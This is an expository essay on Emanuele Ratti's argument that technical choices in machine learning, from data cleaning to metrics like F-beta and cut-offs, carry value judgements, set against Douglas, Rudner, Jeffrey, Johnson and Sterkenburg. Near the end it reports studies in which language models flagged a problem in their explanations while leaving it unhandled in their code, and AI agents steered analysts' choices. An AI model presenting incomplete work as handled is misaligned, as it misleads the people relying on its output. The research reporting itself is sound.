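# Emanuele Ratti on values in machine learning and data science

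## Values in science and the steps of building a model

Emanuele Ratti is a philosopher of science at the University of Bristol who works on biology and artificial intelligence. He argues that the people who build machine-learning systems, which derive their rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer, make value judgements at every stage, from preparing the data to choosing how to measure performance. Most of those judgements look like routine technical choices, so he thinks practitioners need to learn to notice the ethical side of their work.

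Before Bristol, Ratti spent almost five years at the University of Notre Dame and a little over two at Johannes Kepler University Linz. He took his doctorate in Milan, in a programme that, according to the University of Bristol's *Dr Emanuele Ratti* page, embedded philosophers in biomedical laboratories. That may partly explain why he pays so much attention to the daily work of technical people.

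His claim about machine learning extends an older dispute about science, and most of its vocabulary comes from there.

### The value-free ideal

Philosophers in that dispute sort values into two groups. Epistemic values are qualities people prize because they serve knowledge, such as accuracy or simplicity. Ratti often calls them cognitive values. Non-epistemic values are moral, social, political or practical, such as fairness, safety or low cost. A choice is value-laden when it depends on, or promotes, a judgement about what is good or desirable. The value-free ideal is the view that non-epistemic values should play no part in scientific inference, the step from evidence to conclusion.

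The value-free ideal is much narrower than its name suggests. A researcher who studies malaria because it kills children has made a moral choice, and defenders of the ideal do not object. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas (2000) lists three places where almost everyone accepts such values: the choice of problems, the uses society makes of the results, and ethical limits on method, such as the rule against experimenting on people without their consent. All three lie outside the inference itself, where the ideal allows only epistemic values. Because it allows these, Douglas calls "value-free" a somewhat inaccurate label in a later survey, *Values in Science*. Drawing on her 2009 book on the subject, she dates the ideal's modern form to the Cold War and to a debate that began around 1950.

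So a critic of this ideal has to show that non-epistemic values enter the inference itself, not just that scientists are human or that funding is political. There are two standard arguments for this claim.

### Underdetermination

Suppose an experiment yields three points: (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The line y = x passes through all of them. So does the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the added product is zero at each point. At x = 4, the line predicts 4 and the curve predicts 10. A fourth measurement could eliminate one of the two, but multiplying in another factor then gives a new rival that fits all four points. When the same data fit many different hypotheses, the choice between them is underdetermined. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, Helen Longino makes the general point that no amount of empirical data can single out one theory.

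Nearly everyone would choose the line because it is simpler. Simplicity is a standard that the scientist brings to the data, not part of the data. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Thomas Kuhn named five such standards: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (whether a theory leads to new findings). He thought of them as values because they guide a choice without dictating it. Two scientists can accept all five and still disagree if one cares more about scope and the other about simplicity. Isaac Levi had earlier called the rules that narrow such choices "canons of inference", and the phrase also appears in the literature on machine learning.

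The values on Kuhn's list supplement the evidence, but they are epistemic, so the value-free ideal still stands at this point. Longino objects to the list. She proposed a second one, drawn from feminist work in the sciences, which includes novelty and "ontological heterogeneity", roughly a readiness to treat the individuals under study as different from one another. Novelty directly conflicts with consistency with accepted theory. When accepted theories contain sexist assumptions, a scientist who insists on consistency protects those assumptions, whether she means to or not. Douglas gives the example of early primatology, where researchers gathered evidence carefully and followed the usual standards of inference but still reached sexist conclusions, because they tested only the theories they had thought of, against background assumptions they had not examined.

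A defender of the ideal can accept all of this about primatology and reply that the values were a contaminant that better science would remove. Douglas concedes that this reply is open. Underdetermination shows that *moral* values must fill the gap only if we also assume that no clean line separates them from Kuhn's kind of value, and that assumption is much more contentious than the point about curves.

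### Inductive risk

The second argument leaves the distinction between the two kinds of value in place. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) starts from the premises that scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses, and that no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. We ask for more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic detonation would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had put the question in that form.

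Carl Hempel later named this problem inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on inconclusive evidence. Values come in when someone weighs the harm such an error would do.

A little arithmetic makes the argument exact. The rule comes from decision theory: weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action, and take the action with the best total. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to call a patient back after a scan. She judges a missed tumour nine times as bad as a false alarm, so she gives a miss a cost of 9, a false alarm a cost of 1, and a correct decision no cost. Let p be the probability that there is a tumour. Sending the patient home has an expected cost of 9p. Calling her back has an expected cost of 1 − p. Calling her back is the better choice when

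9p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

If the doctor thinks the two errors are equally bad, the same steps give p > 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A patient whose scan puts the probability at 0.2 would then go home, whereas under the first weighting she would come back for tests on the same evidence. The doctor could not find out from further scans whether nine was the right number.

The calculation also shows the weak point in Rudner's argument. The moral judgement changed the threshold but not p, so why shouldn't the scientist only report p?

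Richard Jeffrey (1956) makes this objection in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine and the hypothesis that it contains no active virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might well be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who accepts the hypothesis once and for all must fail one of them. Using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. For a general law of nature, which may be applied in endlessly many situations, Jeffrey thinks it is meaningless even to speak of *the* seriousness of a mistake. He concludes that the scientist should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each apply their own values.

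Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that settling on the figure p already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that acceptance needs a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view, along with the fact that Maxwell's equations appear in physics textbooks as laws, with no degree of confirmation attached.

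Jeffrey seems to have the stronger argument in this narrow exchange. A forecaster can be 70 per cent confident of rain without separately accepting that her confidence is 70 per cent. Saying "70 per cent" in public, to people who will act on it, is a different matter. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument, but gives a new argument for his conclusion as it applies to scientists who advise governments, based partly on this difference between private and public decisions.

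Douglas has a stronger reply. Rudner and Hempel looked only at the end of an inquiry, when the scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. But a scientist can also make consequential errors when choosing a method, classifying a doubtful observation, or interpreting the results. Douglas's examples come from animal studies of whether dioxins cause cancer. Researchers compare dosed animals with undosed ones, and both groups develop some tumours, so the researchers have to decide how large a difference counts as an effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false positives (harmless doses that look dangerous) and more false negatives (dangerous doses that look harmless). Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both. The probability that Jeffrey's doctor receives therefore already rests on several such decisions, and she can't redo them with her own values because she never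 sees them.

A follower of Jeffrey could demand that scientists also assign a probability at each of these earlier points and combine them all at the end. That might work in principle, but scientists seldom do anything like it, and Jeffrey admitted to "great practical difficulties".

Douglas holds that scientists may use values here to weigh the consequences of error, but never as evidence. If a chemical's safety would be convenient, that is no reason to believe the chemical is safe.

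### How supervised learning works

Most of the systems in Ratti's argument use supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples already labelled with the right answer. Suppose a hospital wants software that flags tumours on scans. Its engineers first need labelled data, in this case a few thousand old scans, each marked "tumour" or "no tumour". The label might come from a biopsy or a radiologist's reading, and the two will sometimes disagree. Next, the program needs features, the properties of each case that it may use, such as the size and density of a shadow or the patient's age. In older methods, an engineer picks them. A modern neural network derives most of its features from the raw image, though people still choose which images and records it uses.

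The engineers then split the data. A learning algorithm goes through the larger part, the training set, and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as it can. The result is the model, a mathematical rule that takes in a new scan and returns an answer or a score. Since a model could do well on the training set by memorising it, the engineers try it on the remaining scans, the test set, and grade it with a metric. The sequence from defining the problem to using the finished model is the pipeline.

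Both of the arguments about science apply quite literally here. In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti uses the example of telling French Bulldogs from Boston Terriers by height and weight. A rule might classify a dog as a French Bulldog if its height is below one cut-off and its weight is above another. If the engineers put no limit on the form of the rule, a great many rules will make about equally few errors on the dogs already measured but classify the next dog differently, as happened with the line and the curve. The algorithm can pick a rule only if something restricts the candidates beforehand. Computer scientists call such a restriction an inductive bias, a term that doesn't imply prejudice.

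Inductive risk enters most visibly with the metric. Imagine a test set of 1,000 scans, 50 of which show tumours, and three models with the following results:

| Model | Tumours missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost if a miss counts 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 100 | 89.5% | 145 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 97% | 190 |
| Always answers "no tumour" | 50 | 0 | 95% | 450 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. By that metric B ranks first and A ranks last, below a program that never finds a tumour. But A is the best of the three for the doctor who thinks a missed tumour is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A also has higher sensitivity, the share of real tumours that a model catches, at 90 per cent to B's 60. Ranking models by accuracy treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, so an engineer who uses it out of habit has taken a position on how bad each error is, whether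 or not she has thought about it.

Jeffrey's division of labour has a counterpart here. Many models return a score between 0 and 1, and the hospital can set its own cut-off. If the scores behave like probabilities (about a fifth of scans scored 0.2 show tumours), the hospital can apply its own values when it chooses the cut-off. But it still depends on earlier choices of labels, patients and features, as Douglas argued about the dioxin studies.

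### The debate moves to machine learning

Philosophers made this connection explicitly around 2020. In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Justin Biddle (2020) examined programs that estimate whether an offender will commit another crime, including the proprietary kind at issue in *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a court case about their use in sentencing. Drawing on work on inductive risk, he argued that designing and developing such a system requires people to make decisions that involve trade-offs, and that how they settle those trade-offs reflects their values. He added that in many cases these decisions significantly affect people's lives, and in some cases they affect people unequally. For example, someone must decide whether "reoffending" means a new arrest or a new conviction, which past records the program should learn from, and how many harmless people it may label dangerous for each dangerous one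 it misses. Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argued more abstractly that even an ideal engineer could not build a value-free algorithm. The idea that algorithms involve values has since spread quickly. Tom Sterkenburg, who finds some of the arguments for it too hasty, notes in *Values in Machine Learning* that a machine-learning textbook now repeats it as settled.

Ratti belongs to this group and takes his description of induction largely from Johnson, but he includes more in the canons of inductive inference. In machine learning, he counts any choice that shapes the final model, even setting a parameter or cleaning a data set before training begins. He and his co-author Mark Graves went through these small choices phase by phase.

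## Ratti's case that technical choices are value judgements

In *Cultivating Moral Attention*, Ratti and Graves (2021) divide a data-science project into seven stages, from defining the problem to evaluating feedback on the finished system. They concentrate on the third, in which data scientists explore their data and prepare it for modelling. People working on AI ethics had largely ignored this stage, probably because it looks like routine work. That makes it a hard test of the claim that data scientists make value judgements at every stage.

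In their example, a team searches electronic health records for social determinants of health, which are circumstances, such as income, neighbourhood and access to a clinic, that affect how likely people are to fall ill. The team wants to predict which patients with diabetes or cardiovascular disease need help.

### Patients who drop out of the data

About 80 per cent of the records export cleanly. The other 20 per cent are scans and faxes, which the team would first have to put through text-recognition software, and that could take a very long time. The prudent course is to start with the clean records and come back to the scans later. But if the scans come mostly from small clinics in underserved neighbourhoods, setting them aside leaves those patients out of the data and makes the lack of care in their area harder to notice.

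In an invented example, 8,000 patients have clean records and 2,000 have scanned ones. Trouble getting fresh food affects 10 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, which is 800 people in each. A team that skips the scans leaves out a fifth of the patients but half of the people it was looking for, and it estimates the rate at 10 per cent when the true figure is 16. Testing won't reveal the mistake if the test set comes from the same clean records.

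Ratti and Graves say the team must at least find out why those records are scans and compare the two groups of patients on factors such as income, employment and access to health facilities, though they don't say it must always process every scan.

Other data are missing because nobody collected them. Following work by Donald Rubin in 1976, statisticians distinguish three situations. Values are missing completely at random when the gaps have nothing to do with the patients, as when a laboratory drops a tray of samples. They are, confusingly, called missing at random when the gaps depend only on recorded information. If one insurer pays for fewer blood tests, and the records include each patient's insurer, an analyst can correct for the difference. Values are missing not at random when the gaps depend on the unrecorded values themselves or on other related factors that weren't recorded.

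Ratti and Graves imagine a study of a programme that gives people with diabetes better access to nutritious food. The researchers will measure its effect through blood sugar, so they choose participants who have regular glucose tests. A patient who can't afford the bus to the clinic has few test results, so the researchers leave her out. But her lack of transport is also why she needs the programme, since it may keep her from reaching a shop with fresh vegetables.

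Without further assumptions, researchers cannot use the recorded data to test whether values are missing at random or not at random, because they would need the missing values to do so. Both explanations fit the same records, so this is another case of underdetermination. Ratti and Graves conclude that the question "has no purely statistical solution" and requires knowledge of the patients' lives. They suggest adding variables such as the travel time to the clinic by public transport, or the distance to the nearest grocery shop with a wide choice of fresh food.

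This may show only that the researchers need to know more about diabetes, not that they need moral values. An epidemiologist with no interest in ethics could ask about the bus fare because she wants the right answer. Ratti and Graves partly accept this, granting that someone attending to social or political factors might discover some of the same things. But checking takes time, and somebody has to decide when the team has checked enough. That decision should depend on what happens to patients if the team is wrong, so it is one of the early points of inductive risk that Douglas described.

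The same is true of smaller choices in data preparation. Sorting patients into bands by body mass index makes the data easier to handle, but Ratti and Graves point out that bands adjusted for sex and ethnicity can give better predictions, and so better access to treatment. An analyst who records only whether a patient owns a mobile phone loses the difference between a smartphone and an older handset, which may matter a great deal for finding health information. Even the spelling in a patient's notes can reflect how overworked the staff were. In most of these examples, careful technical work and concern for the patient favour the same choice. They are more likely to conflict when the purpose changes, and Ratti and Graves mention that a hospital could use the same methods to find expensive patients and cut their costs.

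### A convenient label

Ratti and Graves also give a real example. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial program that helps American health systems find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. The program uses each patient's predicted health costs as a proxy for need, which seems reasonable because sick people tend to have higher costs and insurers already record them. But because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on White patients who are just as ill. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5.

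An ordinary accuracy check could easily have missed this, because the program was good at predicting costs, which were the wrong target. Zhang and Coston (2026) note in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* that the scores appeared well calibrated by race with respect to costs, meaning that they matched what care for Black and White patients went on to cost.

Ratti and Graves describe the mistake as a choice of features, but it was the choice of label. They also go too far when they say that the tool ignores people without proper access to care, since the study found that it underrated their needs. Still, the case supports their argument better than their own examples do. Researchers measured the harm, which required no statistical error, only a decision about what "need" would mean in the data.

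### Specifying values and choosing between them

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) gives a more general account of such decisions. The claim that they are value-laden is weak on its own, since a carpenter who picks a stronger screw also promotes something desirable. Ratti strengthens it by describing how much people have to settle before a word like "representative" or "accurate" can guide any work. Here he focuses mainly on cognitive values, which he thinks other writers on algorithms have neglected, and he describes two kinds of deliberation about them.

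Ratti calls one of these judgements "value specification". Everyone wants representative data, but a data set can match the population in ethnicity but not in income, or in the equipment that produced the scans. Everyone also wants systems to be parsimonious with computing resources. Ratti takes three measures of this from work by Lindauer and Hutter: elapsed time, the number of arithmetic operations, and the number of passes through the training data. A program that makes few passes may still be slow if each pass requires a lot of arithmetic. Until someone picks a measure, an engineer can't tell which program is more parsimonious.

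People have to make a value choice when two desirable things conflict. In Ratti's example, a medical team that wants its data to represent underserved areas may have to accept poor records full of gaps, while a team that insists on data quality may have to leave those areas out. Even if the team knows exactly how many gaps there are, it still has to decide how many to accept.

Ratti also mentions the F-beta measure, a common way to grade a classifier. It combines precision, P, the share of the model's alarms that are correct, with recall, R, the share of real cases that the model finds (the same quantity as sensitivity). The formula is

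F = (1 + b²)PR / (b²P + R),

where b is a number that the user picks. A larger b gives more weight to recall. The following figures are an invented illustration, for a test set with 300 tumours:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Tumours missed | False alarms | F at b = 0.5 | F at b = 1 | F at b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 120 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 30 | 180 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

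Model A finds 180 tumours and raises 200 alarms, while model B finds 270 and raises 450. With the same models and patients, the two tie at b = 1, model B wins at b = 2, and model A wins by the same margin at b = 0.5.

It is tempting to treat b = 1, the version people most often report, as the neutral setting. Rewriting the formula in terms of counts shows why it isn't:

F = (1 + b²) × found / [(1 + b²) × found + b² × missed + false alarms].

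At b = 1, a missed tumour and a false alarm have the same weight in the denominator. But the score also rises with the number of tumours found, and model B finds 90 more, so the models tie even though A makes 140 errors and B makes 210. Someone who thought the two kinds of error equally bad would prefer A. If a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, A's errors are as bad as 120c + 20 false alarms and B's are as bad as 30c + 180, and these are equal only when c is about 1.8. An engineer who calls the models equal because their usual scores match has, in this comparison, treated a miss as nearly twice as bad as a false alarm.

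Ratti presents F-beta as an example of specification because it makes "predictive power" precise, but it is equally a choice between precision and recall, so his two categories overlap. Predictive power is a cognitive value, but as Ratti says, the best reason for preferring one b to another is the harm that each kind of error does to patients. A hospital given the raw counts could choose its own b, just as it could set its own cut-off, but this would not help patients whose records were not in the test set.

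### Systems that build their own features

All of this assumes that people are making the decisions. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that computational science relies on methods that push people away from the centre of the pursuit of knowledge. A simulation may involve so many steps, at such speed, that no person or group could check them all. He called a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know every element relevant to justifying the result, and *essentially* opaque to someone who, by nature, could never know them all.

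Humphreys later extended the idea to deep neural networks. People design the network, but it develops its internal representations during training, and these may not match any human concept. Ratti restates the worry as a loss of "epistemic control". To have this control, scientists must be able to establish that a system's results reflect the standards of their field (he calls this tracking), and at least one of them must be able to follow how the system works (tracing). For example, a network might label scans as cancerous because of a hospital's stamp in the corner. If scientists can't tell that the stamp is responsible, they can't establish whether the labels have a medical basis.

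Ratti replies that opacity matters only for some goals. A biologist who wants to explain how a cancer develops needs to know what the parts of the model stand for, but one who only wants to sort tumours into types can compare the results with clinical and laboratory measures. He adds that the internal representations are only one part of a machine-learning system. People still define the problem, curate the data, and specify and choose the values by which they judge the model, so they keep at least partial control.

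That seems right, though limited, and Humphreys could accept much of it. In 2008 he distinguished a fully automated science from a "hybrid scenario" in which people and machines work together, and he expected science to remain hybrid in the near term. He argued that nobody can examine every step, which is compatible with people choosing the data and the metric. Sullivan's *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* gives Ratti some support by arguing that the higher the stakes, the more validation and transparency a model needs. If so, how much opacity is tolerable also depends partly on non-epistemic values.

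The harder problem for Ratti is that some of the choices on his list are being automated. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, describe how this happened in psychiatric brain imaging. With older methods, researchers decided which properties of a scan might matter, such as cortical thickness, and measured them. A convolutional neural network derives features from the pixels. It passes a small grid of numbers, set by training, over each region of the image, computes a weighted sum there, and repeats the process on the results. These features may mean nothing to a psychiatrist, and producing them requires no knowledge of psychiatry. Termine and colleagues call such work "theory-indifferent", meaning that knowledge of the field may help but isn't necessary. They say the same of fitting the model's parameters and, with more qualifications, of choosing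 its general architecture, which engineers can now partly automate too.

In his reply to Humphreys, Ratti discusses the representations themselves. He says only that an analogous argument applies to how systems construct them, and that he lacks the space to give it. That argument would cover fewer choices. When a network builds its own features, no analyst decides whether to separate smartphones from older handsets, which removes one of the occasions for judgement that Ratti and Graves described. Much judgement remains, because people still choose the records, labels, metric and cut-off, and must now also decide whether to use automated features at all. One of these choices, the label, caused the harm in the health-cost program.

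A technical step can also involve a value judgement even when it doesn't depend on theory. Termine and colleagues observe that engineers can use the same loss function, the measure of error that training tries to minimise, for cancer risk and for personal finance. One common loss function squares each error, so a single error of 10 counts as much as a hundred errors of 1. Another uses the absolute size of each error, so an error of 10 counts only as much as ten errors of 1. An engineer can use either without knowing any medicine. But if she reuses one from finance to predict cancer risk, she also carries over a judgement about how bad large errors are, which may not suit the patients.

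Automating the entire analysis doesn't remove the choices either. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents carry out nearly 5,000 analyses on three data sets. For each data set, every agent received the same hypothesis and the same quantity to estimate. The agents still chose different variables and statistical methods, and they often reached opposite conclusions, even in the 67 per cent of runs that passed an automated audit for validity. Agents that the researchers strongly encouraged to look for support found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the data set, than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. Much of that gap came from prompts that openly asked for favourable results, but merely calling the hypothesis plausible had a modest effect. The people who wrote the prompts and picked the models therefore influenced the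 conclusions without making any of the individual analytic choices.

### When nobody chooses

Ratti writes that machine-learning systems reflect the values of the people who design them. Yet practitioners often leave b at 1 because F1 is the score people usually report, or leave the cut-off at 0.5 because that is the software's default. Calling this a value judgement is odd if the person never considered the alternatives.

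P. D. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, examines the same difficulty in science generally. He starts from the thesis that anyone who announces a judgement of fact is trading the chance of believing something true against the risk of believing something false, and he collects apparent counterexamples. A student applies the usual threshold for statistical significance that her teachers taught her, unaware of the trade-off behind it. A physicist orders a Geiger counter from a catalogue and doesn't know what every part does. Someone relies on software whose workings are a trade secret. A philosopher helping biologists count grasshoppers in a rain forest is too inexperienced to estimate how often she gets it wrong. The trade-off doesn't plausibly reflect the person's own values in any of these cases.

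One could reply that they all should have thought about it. Magnus rejects this because the demand would never end. Beliefs about the consequences of error can also be wrong, and those errors have consequences too. He says instead that the trade-off exists whether or not anyone considers it, and that the values behind it may belong to an institution or to people in the past. Statisticians understood the significance threshold when they set it, even if the student doesn't. He borrows the term "value inertia" for the way old practices preserve old values. Some inertia is healthy, since a laboratory that reconsidered every convention would get nothing done, but institutions need some way to revisit a convention when circumstances change.

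This saves much of Ratti's position. A hospital that uses an inherited cut-off is acting on somebody's view of how bad each error is, and it can ask whether it shares that view. But Magnus also concedes a point that doesn't fit Ratti's wording. He imagines an engineer on a deadline who ships whatever works, and the resulting trade-off may not reflect the values of the user, the company or anyone else. A default cut-off of 0.5 in a general-purpose library could easily be like this, because its developers weren't thinking about tumours. Patients still bear the consequences, so the choice is ethically relevant, but it would be wrong to say that anyone judged a missed tumour to be no worse than a false alarm. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that every technical choice settles a question of value than the claim that every technical choice expresses a value judgement.

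Some default technical choices now come from language models that write prediction code. Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a problem that arises when past decisions have altered the recorded outcomes. Suppose a child-welfare agency wants to know how much danger a child would be in if it did nothing. Its records include children it investigated, some of whom did well because it helped them. A model trained on everyone's outcomes may rate similar children as low-risk, so the agency would turn away those who benefit most from help. Under suitable assumptions, the remedy is to train the model only on children who received no intervention.

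When the prompt gave no hint, none of the six models in the first round did this or anything equivalent for child welfare or health care. Five newer models did so in 23 per cent of child-welfare responses and 2 per cent of health-care responses. In 57 per cent of their child-welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not deal with it in the code. They almost always got it right once the prompt described the intervention and what the predictions were for, so an analyst who knows to specify these can usually get the right code.

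She may not notice there is anything to ask for. Zhang and Coston cite a study in which expert analysts worked with AI agents that had randomly assigned preferences about outcome measures, comparison methods, target populations and weighting. The analysts followed their agent's preference in 86 per cent of those choices.

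## Whether values enter inductive inference itself

Most of the choices Ratti and Graves describe come before or after the step in which an algorithm generalises from its data. A defender of the value-free ideal could concede that non-epistemic values shape all of those choices and still hold that this step involves only epistemic values. Johnson disagrees. She thinks that even an ideal engineer couldn't build a value-free algorithm, and she sets aside biased data and commercial pressure to concentrate on the inference.

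### Johnson's argument against sorting the canons

Johnson counts both Kuhn's list of values and the parameters and constraints of a machine-learning program among the canons of inductive inference, which settle questions the data leave open. The value-free ideal would admit only epistemic canons. Drawing on Longino, Johnson argues that nobody can separate the epistemic canons from the non-epistemic ones.

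Part of her argument concerns how engineers justify their choice of model. An engineer might choose a model of a fixed form because it is simpler, or a more flexible one because it allows for more variety among the cases. If asked why simplicity should matter more here, the engineer will probably have to mention what the program is for and where people will use it, which are partly social and political matters. Appealing only to simplicity again would be circular.

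The other part concerns what an epistemic value amounts to in a particular society. In 1992 the American drug regulator approved the sleeping pill Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women, although the trials had ignored average differences in metabolism between them. Twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should, and many were unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson blames an allegiance to simplicity. She argues that the trial researchers assumed one kind of patient, and assumed a man because their society treats men as the standard case.

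The Ambien case shows less than Johnson wants. The assumption that everyone metabolizes the drug the same way was false, so a researcher who cared only about accuracy already had a reason to reject it. A defender of the value-free ideal can call this bad science, as with the sexist primatology. The argument about justification is harder to dismiss, but it works only if the engineer has no epistemic reasons left to give when someone asks her why, and Sterkenburg thinks she often has good ones.

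### What a learning rule can guarantee

Sterkenburg separates general learning rules from the assumptions that engineers add for a particular domain. His main example of a general rule is empirical risk minimisation. The engineer fixes a model class, the set of models that the algorithm may choose from, and the algorithm picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. For the bulldogs and terriers, the class might contain 1,000 pairs of cut-offs for height and weight.

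Why trust the winner on new dogs? Suppose that old and new cases are independent draws from the same source. The training error of any one candidate is then an average over n cases, and the probability that it differs from the candidate's true error rate by more than ε/2 is at most 2exp(−nε²/2). If the class has N candidates, the probability that at least one of them is off by that much is at most N times as large. If none is, the winner's true error rate is at most ε above that of the best candidate in the class. To keep the probability of failure below δ, it is enough that

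n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2N/δ).

With ε and δ both at 0.05, about 8,500 examples are enough for 1,000 candidates, and about 14,000 for a million. Sterkenburg relies on a more general theorem, which uses a measure of the class's capacity instead of the number of candidates. Both versions of the guarantee hold whatever the source of the data is like, and an engineer who wants accurate predictions can cite either one without mentioning her society or its politics.

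But the guarantee only compares the chosen model with the others in its class, and they might all be bad. Suppose an algorithm has seen ten labelled dogs and must now classify two more. There are four possible pairs of labels, and whatever the algorithm answers, one of those pairs makes both answers wrong. More generally, the no-free-lunch theorems show that every learning algorithm does badly in some situations. No model class is good in all of them, so an engineer has to assume something about the situation she is in.

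Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, uses such a theorem to argue that non-epistemic values are essential to choosing a theory. She reasons that, without assumptions, accuracy can't favour one hypothesis over another. Other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, would then need a justification that doesn't rest on accuracy. It is hard to see what purely epistemic justification they could have, so non-epistemic values are the natural alternative.

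Dotan makes a stronger claim, that all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy. In the example with two dogs, this follows if the four pairs of labels are equally likely, because every algorithm then gets one dog right on average. Sterkenburg objects that this weighting is far from neutral, because it amounts to assuming that each new label is a coin toss unrelated to anything seen before, so there is nothing to learn. He grants that Dotan doesn't need the stronger claim, since the need for assumptions follows without it.

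His main objection is that an assumption can have an epistemic motive without resting on a general virtue like simplicity. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues built a neural network to read handwritten digits from US mail, each an image of 16 by 16 pixels. They knew that a detector for a stroke or a corner is likely to be useful all over the image, so they had the network apply the same small set of weights everywhere, which rules out a great many models. Connecting each of 256 pixels to each of 256 units requires 65,536 weights, while a five-by-five patch reused across the image requires 25. LeCun's group chose this restriction because of what they believed about the shapes of digits, and if they were right, it would make the network more accurate.

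Dotan could ask what justifies the belief about digits, and then what justifies that justification. But nobody has a foundation that assumes nothing about the world. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that any argument from past regularities already assumes that they will continue. Sterkenburg notes that moral values don't provide such a foundation either, since otherwise they would solve Hume's problem. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), he accepts that no choice of a simple model class has an absolute justification, and defends a justification relative to the class. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), which he wrote with Peter Grünwald, similarly argues that many standard algorithms need a model as an input alongside the data and are justified relative to that model.

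### What Sterkenburg concedes

None of this makes machine learning value-free, and Sterkenburg doesn't claim it does. LeCun's group wanted few misclassified digits, but their training method needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and a count of mistakes changes in jumps, so they minimised the squared error instead. Computational convenience also influenced other details, such as the weights' starting values, and knowledge of digits didn't force any of these choices. Even the assumption that the data are independent draws from one source is made partly because it simplifies the mathematics. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such convenience belongs with moral and social values.

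He also doubts that anyone can keep the learning step isolated for long. The loss function helps define the problem but is also part of the algorithm, and engineers can write a fairness condition into it. He concludes that non-epistemic judgements are inevitable in practice, and he doesn't try to answer the argument from inductive risk, which philosophers generally consider the strongest one. But he rejects the idea that epistemic reasons reduce to non-epistemic ones.

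On that point he seems to be right. LeCun's group had a reason for reusing the weights that would have been equally good in a society with different politics. But digit recognition is a favourable example. The networks for brain scans that Termine and colleagues discuss may include the same knowledge about images as the digit reader, but no knowledge of psychiatry. Knowledge of images is a good epistemic reason for the architecture, but it doesn't help decide which patients a model should distinguish.

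Sterkenburg mentions Ratti only in footnotes, one of which cites him for ideas similar to Johnson's. Sterkenburg's objection mostly doesn't apply to Ratti. Ratti says he prefers the word "canons" because it leaves open whether these assumptions are epistemic, a question he calls a minefield. He therefore doesn't need Johnson's argument that nobody can separate the epistemic assumptions from the rest.

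Because of this caution, Ratti can't reach her conclusion. One of his canons is the decision of two biologists, Down and Hubbard, to leave human chromosome 22 out of a data set. They didn't explain it, and it may have had nothing to do with morality. If canons include every choice that shapes the final model, the fact that every model needs canons doesn't show that every model needs moral values. Ratti has to argue case by case, as he and Graves did with the scanned health records. Also, some of the choices he counts as canons, such as the metric for judging a finished model, lie outside the learning step, so a defender of the value-free ideal could accept them.

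### The assumption behind the canons

In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti claims that the ethics of machine learning has mostly been about the canons and has overlooked the assumption that the future resembles the past, which philosophers call the uniformity of nature. The canons narrow down the ways in which the future might resemble the past, but they are useful only if it does so at all. The guarantee for empirical risk minimisation depends on a version of this assumption, since new cases have to come from the same source as old ones.

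Ratti finds the assumption that future cases will resemble past ones harmless in biology. A transcription start site is roughly the place on a stretch of DNA where a cell begins copying a gene into RNA. Biologists know a good deal about these sites, for example that they often lie near a short sequence called a TATA box, but an algorithm can learn to find them from labelled sequences without any of this theory. This works because start sites in new samples will look like those in past samples. Ratti regards the uniformity of nature as an epistemic norm here, meaning that anyone who wants to predict and control such things ought to rely on past cases, and start sites have no plans that a prediction could ignore.

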